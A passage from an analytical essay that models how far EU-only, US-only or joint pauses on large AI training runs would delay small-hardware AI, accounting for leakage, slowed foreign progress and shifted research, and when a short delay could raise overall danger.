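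- Each country's share of this research equals its share of computing capacity: 5 per cent for the EU, 72 for the US and 77 for both.
- Half of the research in the pausing countries stops, because it depends on large-scale work. The rest continues as before.
- Under a US-only or joint pause, developers elsewhere make 20 per cent less progress because they have less to copy. The earlier estimate of 46 per cent was for a complete stop, and here half of the research continues. An EU-only pause doesn't slow them.
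- Leakage is 90 per cent from the EU, where developers can easily move to the US. It is 60 per cent from the US if chips can leave freely, slightly more than in China's bitcoin ban, and 25 per cent from a joint pause with chip exports held back.

If *q* is the share of world progress that stops directly, *L* the leakage, *s* the pausing countries' share and *d* the slowdown elsewhere, the delay in months is

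12 × [*q*(1 − *L*) + *d*(1 − *s*)].

| Case | World progress stopped directly | Assumed leakage | Delay from a one-year pause | Leakage at which the delay vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0% | None | None | Not applicable |
| EU only | 2.5% | 90% | About a day | 100% |
| US only, chips free to leave | 36% | 60% | 2.4 months | 116% |
| US and EU, chip exports held back | 38.5% | 25% | 4 months | 112% |

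Leakage is unlikely to exceed 100 per cent, so under these assumptions relocation alone probably wouldn't cancel the delay from a US-only or joint pause, though it could make the delay very short.

The share of research that depends on large-scale work affects the delay much more. If that share were a tenth instead of a half, and the slowdown abroad shrank in proportion, a US-only pause would delay small-hardware AI by about two weeks and a joint pause by a little over three weeks. If all of the research stopped, the delays would be 4.8 months and 8 months, respectively.

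Researchers who can't do large-scale work might also switch to improving small models. If those who stay in the pausing countries contribute 39 per cent more to small-hardware AI than they did in their old jobs, the delay from a US-only pause disappears. In a joint pause, 16 per cent more is enough, because more of them stay. Above those levels, the pause brings small-hardware AI forward even without further leakage. This seems to be the most plausible way for a poorly designed pause to bring the date closer, and it is a strong argument for covering some efficiency research as well as large training runs.

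The table covers methods for shrinking a model that somebody already knows how to train. If nobody has trained a dangerous model yet, a pause can also delay the first one. A US-only pause might delay it by most of a year, since China needs about that long to catch up. An EU-only pause would hardly affect that date either.

#### When a short delay becomes harmful

A partial pause that fails to delay small-hardware AI does not make anyone less safe unless it also puts less careful developers in the lead or uses up time the world needed to prepare a defence.

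The first kind of harm can begin even while the pause still delays small-hardware AI. Suppose each unit of research is 2.2 times as dangerous outside the pausing countries as inside them, the ratio Gan's model reaches after 18 months. In the US-only case, the pause removes 36 units of danger at home, but relocated research adds 47.5 (21.6 × 2.2). The slowdown among foreign developers removes another 12.3, so the total barely changes. If leakage rose above about 61 per cent, the pause would increase the danger even though it still delayed small-hardware AI by more than two months.

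The corresponding limit for the joint pause is about 57 per cent, far above the assumed 25 per cent. For an EU-only pause, it is close to 100 per cent if European developers move to American companies with similar safety practices. This calculation does not account for which country leads in AI. A US-only or joint pause that lasted much longer than a year would probably give China the lead even with no leakage.

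The second kind of harm depends on how much defensive work continues during the pause. A one-year US-only pause that delays small-hardware AI by 2.4 months adds preparation time only if the paused developers do more than 80 per cent of their normal defensive work. A joint pause, which causes a four-month delay, lowers that threshold to about two-thirds. Companies could exceed either threshold by moving staff and chips from building new models to security and safety research, but a law that only banned training wouldn't require them to.
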